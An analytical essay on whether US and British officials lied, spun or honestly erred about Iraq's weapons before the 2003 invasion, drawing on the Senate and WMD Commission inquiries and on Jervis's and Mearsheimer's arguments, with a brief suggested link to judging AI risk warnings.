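# Lie or honest error: how inquiries and scholars judged the Iraq weapons claims, and whether AI risk claims can be judged the same way

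## What was claimed about Iraq's weapons and what was found

In the months before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush, British Prime Minister Tony Blair and their senior colleagues told the public that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a programme to make nuclear ones. The broadcaster RFE/RL described that threat as the main reason the two governments gave for the war (*U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004). After the invasion, a search lasting more than a year found no stockpiles of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (together called weapons of mass destruction, or WMD) and no active programme to make them.

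People have argued ever since about whether the officials lied, bent the evidence or made a sincere mistake. In doing so, they have mixed the question of whether a speaker believed in the threat with the question of whether the speaker described the evidence for it fairly. A speaker can sincerely believe in a threat and still misrepresent the evidence for it. Both questions also apply to current warnings that advanced AI systems could cause severe harm, since the people giving them often have evidence that the public cannot inspect.

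### From the Gulf War to the invasion

In November 1990, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that the programme had been much larger, and much closer to a bomb, than they had thought. This shock influenced nuclear assessments for years afterwards, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which George W. Bush later appointed to study the agencies' performance. A second shock came in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted to having made 30,165 litres of biological agent before the Gulf War, whereas the agencies had estimated up to 1,000.

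UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 after Saddam blocked their work, and intelligence agencies then had little evidence to work from. As late as December 2000, they noted that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards reviving its nuclear programme. Two sets of reports then hardened their view. One concerned aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were centrifuge parts. The other came from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons factories. The attacks of September 11, 2001 also made missing a threat seem far worse than raising a false alarm.

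The public case for war took shape in the late summer of 2002. Vice President Dick Cheney presented it to veterans on 26 August, and Bush took it to the UN General Assembly on 12 September. The British government published a dossier on 24 September, and Bush gave another long speech in Cincinnati on 7 October. The Senate Democratic Caucus later cited against him a statement he made that autumn, "This regime is seeking a nuclear bomb."

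The intelligence document most closely tied to the war appeared in the middle of this campaign. Members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for it in September 2002. Until then, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's WMD. On 1 October they finished *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). It was a National Intelligence Estimate, which states the agencies' joint judgment and is the most authoritative kind of paper they produce. Three days later the CIA published a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which lacked some of the classified version's caveats. Outsiders could not compare the two until July 2003, when the White House released excerpts from the classified version. *A comparison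 of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, by the Australian Parliament, then marked the words that the public had not seen.

In November 2002 Iraq accepted a new Security Council resolution and let inspectors back in. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Council on 5 February 2003. That month a UN panel examined Iraq's Al Samoud II missiles, and the UN ordered Iraq to destroy them. Iraq was still destroying them when the inspectors withdrew in March. The invasion began on 20 March.

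Few people in Washington argued during these months that Iraq had no banned weapons. The debate, as the Carnegie Endowment observed, was "not over weapons, but over war". Officials' belief in the weapons is easier to accept as sincere because so many others shared it, including people who opposed the invasion. That agreement does much less to show whether officials described the evidence fairly.

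### The October 2002 estimate beside the findings

The US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group to search the country. Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth* dates its work from May 2003 to September 2004. According to the Acronym Institute, the group's first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that his teams had found remnants of programmes but no weapons. Kay resigned in January 2004, and Duelfer, a former UN inspector, completed the work.

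The agencies had been cautious and divided about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In the October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had no bomb and not enough material for one. They expected that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade, most likely between 2007 and 2009, though they had only moderate confidence in those dates. If Iraq obtained fissile material abroad, they judged that it could build one in several months to a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying that the known activities did not "add up to a compelling case", and declined to offer any date. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the findings published with it settled the dispute in the dissenters' favour and went further, concluding that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed ever since.

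The judgments on biological weapons were bolder. Analysts had written in earlier estimates that Iraq could have such weapons, but now they wrote with high confidence that it did. They added that Iraq had mobile facilities that could make as much agent within three to six months as it had produced in all the years before the Gulf War. They put the chance that smallpox was part of the programme at 50 percent. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had abandoned the programme by the mid-1990s. It found no mobile laboratories, and two suspicious trailers that coalition troops had captured turned out to be for making hydrogen. Some issues remained unresolved, including seed stocks that an Iraqi official had kept until 2003 and up to 25 old bombs that nobody could account for.

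The best-known number in the estimate is the 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agent that the agencies judged Saddam had probably stocked, "much of it added in the last year". In the same sentence, they conceded that they had little specific information about the stockpile. According to the WMD Commission, analysts took the lower figure from a 1999 estimate, which relied on gaps in Iraq's accounts to the inspectors. For the upper figure, they considered the size of the stockpile before 1991 and the limits on Iraq's means of delivery. Iraq had in fact never explained 15,000 artillery rockets and about 550 mustard-gas shells listed by the CIA, but the tonnage was mostly an inference about what Iraq could have made and kept. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. Searchers found only a small number of old, abandoned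 munitions.

Iraq was also developing small drones, which most agencies thought were probably meant to spread biological agent. The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed, because the drones' size suggested they were for reconnaissance. The suspicion that Iraq might aim them at the United States rested heavily on an attempt to buy American mapping software. According to the WMD Commission, Iraqi officials later told investigators that the software had come in a package with the autopilots. Investigators found that the drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The drones could have carried biological agent, but there was no evidence that anyone planned to use them that way. The agencies were right that Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly beyond the UN's limit of 150 kilometres, but wrong that it had also hidden up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles.

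The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam would use them, whether he would secretly attack the American homeland, and whether in desperation he would share the weapons with al-Qaeda. Much of the case for acting quickly depended on those three judgments. An official who stated them as firmly as the claim that Iraq had the weapons would have gone well beyond what the analysts had written.

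The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended, a finding that defenders of the war can cite. Investigators found no written plan for this and relied on interviews with his lieutenants. These men had long understood it to be his goal, but they also feared prosecution and had reason to distort their answers. Such an intention might have justified worry about the future, but it did not make the statements about existing weapons true.

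Duelfer and the political scientist John Mearsheimer disagree about whether Saddam brought the error on himself. Duelfer wrote in his final report that Saddam had bluffed about having weapons to deter Iran. In *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer replies that the report contains no proof of a bluff and that Saddam said several times, truthfully, that he had no such weapons. If Mearsheimer is right, the officials cannot cite a bluff, which was one of their better excuses. They can still say that the truth was hard to discover, because according to the WMD Commission only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy stocks and halt work. Saddam's record also made his truthful denials easy to disbelieve.

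### What the possible verdicts mean

A false claim does little to show whether the person who made it lied. Mearsheimer defines truthfulness as stating what one believes, whether or not it turns out to be right. On this view, someone who intends to lie can say something true by accident.

The mildest verdict is honest error, which means the speaker believed a false statement and described the evidence for it fairly. A harsher verdict is motivated bias, which means the speaker sincerely believed the statement, but partly because believing it was convenient. In neither case did the speaker intend to deceive.

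Mearsheimer distinguishes lying from spinning and concealment. A liar states what he knows or suspects to be false so that others will believe it. Mearsheimer also counts as a liar someone who arranges true facts so that the audience will draw a conclusion the speaker knows to be false. A spinner stresses the helpful facts and plays down the unhelpful ones without stating a falsehood. Concealment means withholding facts that would weaken one's case. Mearsheimer admits that the line between lying and spinning is sometimes unclear.

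Overstated certainty does not fit neatly among these. It means presenting a belief, perhaps a sincere one, as better supported by the evidence than it is. The British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot described something close to this when it wrote that judgments about Iraq's weapons "were presented with a certainty that was not justified" (quoted by War on the Rocks).

Suppose a minister tells parliament, "We know Saddam has chemical weapons." That morning she read an assessment in which analysts wrote that he probably has them and that they have little specific information. She has no doubt that he has them, so her belief is sincere, though false. But saying "we know" misstates the evidence she read, and it would have done so even if soldiers had later found nerve gas.

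Whether the speaker lied depends on what the analysts wrote and why she said "we know". If the analysts had themselves written "we know", and she had no reason to doubt them, she made an honest error. If she noticed that they had written "probably" and said "know" anyway, she lied about her evidence, even though she believed the claim. If she had already settled on war and overlooked the word "probably" because it was inconvenient, motivated bias is a better description. A reader who has only a transcript of the speech can't tell which of these happened.

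Mearsheimer accuses the Bush administration of four lies, one of which was its claim to know with complete certainty that Iraq had WMD. He can call this claim a lie without showing that officials privately thought Iraq had disarmed.

### Why analysts and officials need separate verdicts

Analysts write the assessments, and officials decide policy and argue for it in public, usually without having seen the raw reports. An official can therefore repeat an analyst's mistake in good faith. In late September 2002, the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, told Senate committees that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile units for producing biological agents. A senator who repeated that claim had some excuse. An official can also drop the doubts that careful analysts attached to a judgment.

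The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) judges only the intelligence agencies. The commissioners told Bush that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but that the analysts had told him what they believed. The commissioners also faulted the agencies for failing to make clear how much of their analysis was assumption, which comes close to accusing people they considered sincere of overstating their certainty.

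The commissioners did not judge how officials had used the intelligence, because Bush had not asked them to. In the White House's *Executive Order Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (2004), Bush told them to compare prewar intelligence with what the Iraq Survey Group and others had found. They noted that they were "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". In a footnote that The Nation quoted in *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, they called this "a separate issue". The commission therefore did not clear the White House of misusing the intelligence.

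The Senate's investigators took much longer to reach that question. Their inquiry began in June 2003, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The first phase, which Time dates to 9 July 2004, examined the agencies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) next compared prewar assessments with postwar findings. It did not test the officials' own words until June 2008, in *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008). The committee's chairman, John D. Rockefeller, explained in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (2008) that it judged the statements against the intelligence available to the speakers at the time. The committee's companion volume, *Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq Conducted by the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group* (2008), examined two Pentagon offices that had done their own intelligence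 work.

The main official inquiries, in order of publication:

| Date of report | Inquiry | Who set it up | Question it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Hutton inquiry | British government | The circumstances of the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert caught up in a row over the British dossier |
| July 2004 | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, first phase | The committee | Whether the US agencies' prewar assessments were sound |
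| July 2004 | Butler review | British government | How accurate the intelligence was, and how it compared with the government's use of it and with later discoveries |
| September 2004 | Iraq Survey Group | US Secretary of Defense and Director of Central Intelligence | What weapons and programmes Iraq had |
| March 2005 | WMD Commission | President Bush | Why the agencies' assessments differed from the postwar findings |
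| September 2006 | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | The committee | How prewar assessments of weapons and terrorist links compared with postwar findings |
| June 2008 | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | The committee | Whether intelligence supported officials' public statements |
| June 2008 | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | The committee | What intelligence work the two Pentagon offices did |
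| July 2016 | Chilcot inquiry | British government | How Britain took its decisions on Iraq from 2001 to 2009, and what lessons followed |

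## The inquiries of 2004 and 2005 that blamed the intelligence agencies

Two American inquiries, one by the Senate intelligence committee and one by the WMD Commission, reached almost the same verdict on the analysts. They found that the analysts had believed what they wrote about Iraq's weapons and that no official had pressed them to write it, but that they had done their work badly. Both inquiries also found that the analysts had misdescribed their evidence, so the verdict was not quite one of honest error.

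### The Senate report of July 2004

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) is based on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of pages of documents. The committee's staff, many of them former analysts, tried to ignore postwar discoveries until they had finished with the prewar material, so that they would judge the analysts on the information available to them at the time. The White House refused to show the staff the President's Daily Brief, the short secret articles the president receives each morning. The committee's members approved the conclusions unanimously, according to *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004), from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

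The senators' first conclusion was that most of the major judgments in the October 2002 estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The judgments on ballistic missiles were an exception. The raw reports showed that Iraq was capable of making chemical and biological weapons, that it was trying to buy materials with both civilian and military uses, and that it had never fully accounted for its old stocks. An analyst could reasonably infer from this that Iraq might have kept some weapons, but the analysts wrote in the estimate that Iraq "has" them. The senators' second conclusion was that the analysts had presented their judgments as known facts. When the analysts admitted gaps in their knowledge, the admission tended to make Iraq look worse. For instance, they wrote that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so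 good at hiding the rest.

To explain these failures the senators used the term "group think", which the psychologist Irving Janis coined for groups whose members bend their opinions towards what they take to be the consensus. (The political scientist Robert Jervis later objected that Janis was describing small groups that meet face to face, which the agencies were not.) The senators gave several examples. Intelligence collectors had instructions to find out where Iraq was hiding its weapons, but not whether it had any. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied the weapons were lying or ignorant. When UN inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons site in late 2002 and found nothing, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. The agencies also had formal ways of challenging a consensus, such as "red teams" that start from different assumptions, but nobody used them.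 Nor did anyone send the draft estimate to outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

The senators also found a fault they called "layering," in which analysts built new assessments on old ones and left out the old ones' uncertainties. Their clearest example is the chemical weapons judgment. Analysts took the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They relied largely on the truck to infer that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, and largely on those movements to infer that Iraq had resumed production and added to its stockpile within the past year. Readers of the estimate saw that last conclusion but had no way of knowing that it depended on the truck. If each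 of the three inferences had a 70 percent chance of being right, given the one before, all three would be right only about a third of the time.

### What the WMD Commission could see

Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, led the WMD Commission, so people often call its report the Robb-Silberman report. The commission had access to every document the agencies had used to reach their judgments, including the articles on Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief. Its members and staff interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials, but they did not take testimony under oath, and they said they had neither the authority nor the means to assign blame to individuals.

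The daily articles had many of the same flaws as the estimate, and some of their own. Neither the articles nor their headlines had room for doubts. A run of articles on one subject also gave an impression of growing confirmation, even when all of them drew on the same source. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often came as another article, which other officials then read too. Officials who kept asking about Iraq therefore helped to produce the run of articles that impressed them. The commissioners concluded that the Daily Brief had probably conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. This supports the case that Bush was sincere, since he may have read firmer claims than those in the estimate.

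The commissioners thought it reasonable for analysts to start from the idea that Saddam still had weapons, since he had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and hidden whole programmes. They blamed the analysts for letting this hypothesis harden into a presumption, and so coming to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Two cases in the report show how this happened.

### The aluminium tubes

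A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a very strong rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, 7075-T6, that could serve as rotors. The agencies soon obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. CIA analysts judged that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which has most of the US government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

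One way to settle this was to check whether the tubes suited the rocket. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts were the official experts on conventional weapons, said they were a poor choice for it, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, the Army's analysts were wrong about facts they could have looked up. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in its Nasser 81 rockets in 1996. Iraq had declared its use of the same alloy to international inspectors that year, and fourteen other countries had made rockets from it. The Energy Department had published the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but the Center's two main rocket analysts said they had not known them. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied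 to make its own. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

It was harder to judge whether the tubes suited a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they *could* work, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they would work badly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes. To make one bomb a year, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. CIA analysts answered that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that the tubes resembled older designs that Iraq had built without much foreign help. They also hired contractors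 to spin the tubes, and in January 2003 the results suggested that the tubes were too weak. After the CIA objected to the method, the contractors issued a "correction", which the CIA took as proof that the tubes were strong enough but which did not persuade the Energy Department.

Analysts could make almost any fact fit the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. They treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 each for tubes made to a looser standard. Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". CIA analysts suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the American dispute over the tubes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency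 investigated in Iraq and found everything consistent with rockets, the CIA's analysts suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

The analysts had some support for their view, because Iraq was demanding tubes made with a precision that seemed excessive for a rocket. The Iraq Survey Group later traced this partly to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications in the hope of making inaccurate rockets fly straighter. Nobody in Washington could have known that in 2002. But the Energy Department had noticed that the precision was wrong for a centrifuge too, because the tubes would have needed substantial modification to work as rotors.

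The Energy Department nevertheless joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, the movements of nuclear scientists and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA said that it would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies believe" in the estimate hid this disagreement over the main reason for the conclusion from officials, who were by then citing the tubes in public.

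### Curveball

The biological case depended on one asylum seeker, an engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his answers to the Americans, but would not let them interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which gathered intelligence from human sources, circulated almost 100 reports of his claims about mobile biological weapons factories.

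Nobody checked whether the source code-named Curveball was honest. Officers at the Defense HUMINT Service told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that checking sources was the analysts' job. CIA analysts found his story technically plausible and consistent with what they already knew, but those checks could not establish whether he had seen anything he described.

The analysts' language still grew firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had made biological agents, and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. A year later the agencies had high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. By then, three other sources had each supplied one report on mobile facilities. One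 of them came to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense HUMINT Service had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts used it in the estimate.

There were warnings about Curveball too. A Defense Department officer who met him in May 2000 thought he had a terrible hangover, and was surprised by his excellent English because the foreign service had said he spoke none. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still tended to believe much of his story. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch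 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. He added that his service would officially deny having said so.

CIA officials argued over Curveball's reliability at a meeting on 19 December 2002. A senior officer from the division that dealt with the foreign service said nobody should rely on him, because his stories had improved suspiciously over time and he had become less helpful after gaining the right to stay in his new country. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The aide who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst, who knew the case best, and played down the doubts in his written summary.

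Accounts of what happened next differ. The division chief told the commissioners that he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003, and had mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet said that he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball. Two of the division chief's colleagues recalled hearing about the conversation with McLaughlin. The commissioners were confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but could not tell how strongly anyone had expressed them. They found no evidence that anyone had passed the doubts on to Powell.

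After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995, the year he said his office began the secret programme. He had also been abroad when, by his account, he witnessed a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May.

The December meeting is good evidence that the WINPAC analyst was sincere. She defended Curveball to colleagues in private, when dropping him would have done her little harm. But sincerity does not excuse how analysts described the evidence in the estimate. They attributed the claims about mobile factories to multiple sources when nearly all the information came from one, and they called him "credible" when they meant only that his story was technically plausible. Officials who trusted this wording had a better excuse than the people who wrote it.

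### Whether analysts yielded to pressure

The WMD Commission said in Conclusion 26 that the agencies "did not make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure", but that the widespread belief in Saddam's weapons had affected their work. The finding rests mainly on what the analysts said. All those interviewed about Iraq's weapons denied changing a judgment under pressure, and many said they could not see how they could have reached a different judgment.

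Analysts had told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence much the same. A senior CIA manager estimated that Cheney had visited the agency five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, and some people suspected he was using the visits to pressure analysts. Those who had briefed him on Iraq's weapons said he asked probing questions and listened to the answers. The State Department's intelligence bureau had openly dissented in writing on the nuclear programme, and its former head told the commissioners that officials had never pressed for the "right" answer.

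Some testimony suggested that analysts may have felt pressure. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate's staff that "generally it was understood" which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, though he could give no example concerning Iraq. Richard Kerr, who had reviewed the prewar intelligence at Tenet's request, reported that some people had complained informally about officials repeatedly asking the same questions. He would not name them, and he believed the questioning had not changed any judgments. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, three Democratic senators on the committee wrote in a supplement to the 2004 report that officials had pressured analysts by "repetitively tasking" them to revise their judgments.

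Asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test, because those who shaded a judgment to please the White House would have good reason to deny it, and those who did so without noticing would deny it honestly. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, admired most of the commission's work but made a similar complaint in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*. She argued that the commissioners should have looked beyond the narrow question of whether analysts had changed their language under pressure and considered what it was like to work for officials who openly disdained views that differed from their own.

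Slate's *No Politics, Please—We're Spies* called the finding laughable and accused the commissioners of defining politicization so narrowly that only an explicit demand would count. That accusation is not quite fair, because the commissioners also applied a broader definition from the CIA's ombudsman, which covers analysts who skew their work to suit what they imagine officials want. But under that definition too, they had little evidence besides the analysts' word.

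Slate is more persuasive about the Energy Department, which had been right about the tubes but still endorsed the conclusion that the White House favoured. One of the department's analysts told the commissioners that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". A former senior intelligence officer said that its position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The commissioners called the position flawed analysis and noted that the same analyst had denied any political pressure, direct or indirect. Both of the analyst's statements can be true if the department took the White House's preference into account without being asked to. The department's position is the strongest evidence in the report that politics affected a judgment, although there would have been a majority without its vote.

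Other critics pointed to the timing. In January 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004) had already written that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that officials' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. Its president, Jessica Mathews, complained in the Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) that the senators had not explained the shift. Cirincione (2005) put the same point to the WMD Commission in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, asking why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001 if bad management and bad analysis were to blame.

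The commission's chronology shows that new evidence, though bad, was pushing the estimates upwards before the campaign for war began. Analysts began raising their biological estimates in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball. CIA analysts already favoured the centrifuge theory in June 2001, before the September 11 attacks. The chronology does not so easily explain why the agencies became so certain in 2002. The commissioners found one reason in the drafting. In May 2002 the White House had asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, and the staff worked on it alongside the classified estimate that the Senate requested in September. When they tried to make the two agree, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the estimate's key judgments. The commissioners treated this as a procedural mistake, but it meant that a public paper requested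 by the White House had helped to remove expressions of doubt from the classified estimate.

### The analysts who lost their posts

In the summer and autumn of 2003, a WINPAC analyst went to Iraq to investigate Curveball's story and came back convinced that Curveball had made it up. The analyst's office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". The analyst told the WMD Commission that he was later asked to leave WINPAC. According to the analysts, a colleague who wanted to publish a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons was also told to leave. In Conclusion 27, the commissioners wrote that the CIA had taken too long to admit error and that WINPAC had "actively discouraged analysts from investigating errors".

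One of the analysts said that managers were slow to abandon Curveball because of how it would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the CIA's leaders have their offices, and to "downtown", which Cirincione took to mean the White House. Cirincione considered this the most damning passage in the report. He thought that it plainly described politics and contradicted Conclusion 26.

The two analysts lost their posts after the invasion, so their treatment cannot have shaped the October 2002 estimate, but it does make other testimony easier to believe. WINPAC analysts also told the commissioners that managers had rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus on Iraq's weapons and discouraged those that did not. The commissioners accepted that some analysts had thought dissent unwelcome. But they blamed the failure to consider other views less on the political climate than on poor analysis, poor management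 and the pull of consensus in any bureaucracy. In support, they cited an April 2004 staff survey in which 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's whole analytical branch. Iraq analysts do not seem to have worked under unusually intolerant managers.

That is a fair point about managers, but it leaves out the officials above them. Managers might have discouraged dissent because they believed the consensus, or because they knew which answers the White House would welcome. To find out which, someone would have had to question the officials closely about what they had asked for and how they had reacted to answers they disliked. The commissioners did interview several policymakers, contrary to Cirincione's suggestion that they had spoken to no senior official outside the agencies.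 But their mandate limited them to asking how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments.

The CIA's inspector general gave more innocent reasons for the delay in abandoning Curveball. Managers were waiting for the Iraq Survey Group to finish, the agency was still trying to interview him, and WINPAC's own analysts disagreed about him. The agency interviewed him in March 2004, and the Iraq Survey Group issued its report in September. By March 2005, WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

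## Jervis's case that political pressure did not cause the false estimates

Both inquiries concluded that officials had not made analysts change their judgments, but they relied mainly on what the analysts themselves said. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, looked for a better test by asking what else would have happened if pressure had caused the errors, and checking whether those things had happened. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he concluded that pressure could not explain the errors. He had published an early version of the argument in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2006.

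Jervis had consulted for the CIA and chaired the panel that advises it on declassifying historical documents, and his study of Iraq grew out of work for the government. But he began the study expecting to find that political pressure had caused the false estimates, and he later wrote that he "would very much like to blame Bush and Cheney", who he thought had done enormous harm.

### Wrong answers and bad reasoning

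Jervis complains that critics treat a wrong estimate as proof of bad analysis. He asks whether the Senate committee would have written the same report if soldiers had found the weapons. It plainly would not have, although the analysts' reasoning would have been the same. He points out that Colin Powell spent several days questioning intelligence officials before his speech to the UN. Jervis is sure that if Powell had not done this, critics would have said that such questioning would have caught many of the mistakes.

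Jervis agrees with the inquiries that the analysts made serious errors. He particularly stresses their failure to ask what evidence they should expect to see if they were right. For instance, they gave little weight to the lack of evidence that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts other than the tubes.

Jervis argues that correcting these errors would have made the estimates less certain but would not have changed their basic conclusion. He compares the evidence to a case that would succeed in a civil suit but fail in a criminal trial. In his view, the most reasonable assessment in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons.

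Jervis thinks so because the alternative, that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, was hard to believe. Saddam's record counted against it, he still had the money and the technicians, and he had no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors except to hide weapons. Postwar investigators reported a much stranger reason why Iraqi scientists had not accounted for much of the missing anthrax: they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of his anger. Israeli intelligence assigned a team to argue for the alternative, but the team persuaded nobody with influence.

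Jervis argues that the analysts' central mistake was not telling their readers, or fully realizing themselves, how much they were relying on Saddam's past behaviour and how little on recent reports. In effect, he accuses them of overstating their certainty, though he considers them sincere.

### Foreign intelligence services

Jervis easily dismissed the crudest kind of politicization, since managers did not rewrite analysts' papers to suit the White House. Motivated bias was harder to rule out, because analysts who want both to please officials and to meet professional standards can resolve the conflict by coming to believe what the officials believe. British estimates of German power changed in this way in the 1930s, after government policy had changed. In Jervis's confidential interviews, some people hinted at transfers, but nobody blamed their errors on pressure. He did not think this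 settled the matter, so he turned to comparisons.

Jervis first argued that, as far as he could tell, all the intelligence services of governments that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had the weapons, though perhaps with less confidence. They should not have shared this belief if pressure from the White House had created it.

One objection is that these services were not independent of one another. The Germans had supplied Curveball's reports. According to a press report quoted in *History of military intelligence* (2020), the United States also shared much of its intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so analysts in all five countries had mostly the same material. That makes their agreement poor evidence that Iraq had weapons, but it does little to show that pressure caused the error. If foreign analysts read the same bad reports, felt no pressure and still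 got the answer wrong, bad reports were enough to mislead people. The objection is stronger if the Americans passed on their conclusions as well as their intelligence. Jacques Chirac, the French president, suspected that intelligence services influenced one another too much. According to Hans Blix, the UN's chief weapons inspector, he remarked that they "intoxicate each other".

Another objection is that the foreign services did not all agree. Thomas Powers, a writer on intelligence who reviewed Jervis's book, insisted that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had not shared the American view. He cited the Institute for Science and International Security's *U.S. Allies Were Not Persuaded By U.S. Assertions on Iraq WMD*, which quotes a press account that French intelligence saw no nuclear threat from Iraq at the time, and Vladimir Putin's statement in October 2002 that Russia had no trustworthy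 data showing that Iraq had WMD. But Putin was worried enough about the possibility to support inspections, and the French doubts concerned nuclear weapons, a subject on which the American agencies also disagreed. Jervis knew of a French newspaper story about these doubts, and thought it distorted what the Americans and British believed and so exaggerated how much the French differed from them.

Canada is a more serious problem for Jervis's argument. Alan Barnes of Carleton University found in *Getting it Right* that Canadian assessments from 2002 and 2003 were largely correct. In a passage quoted by paNOW, he wrote that the most notable difference from other countries was "the lack of any significant political or other outside pressure" on the analysts. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien made clear at the time that the intelligence he was seeing did not support the American claims, according to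 the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*.

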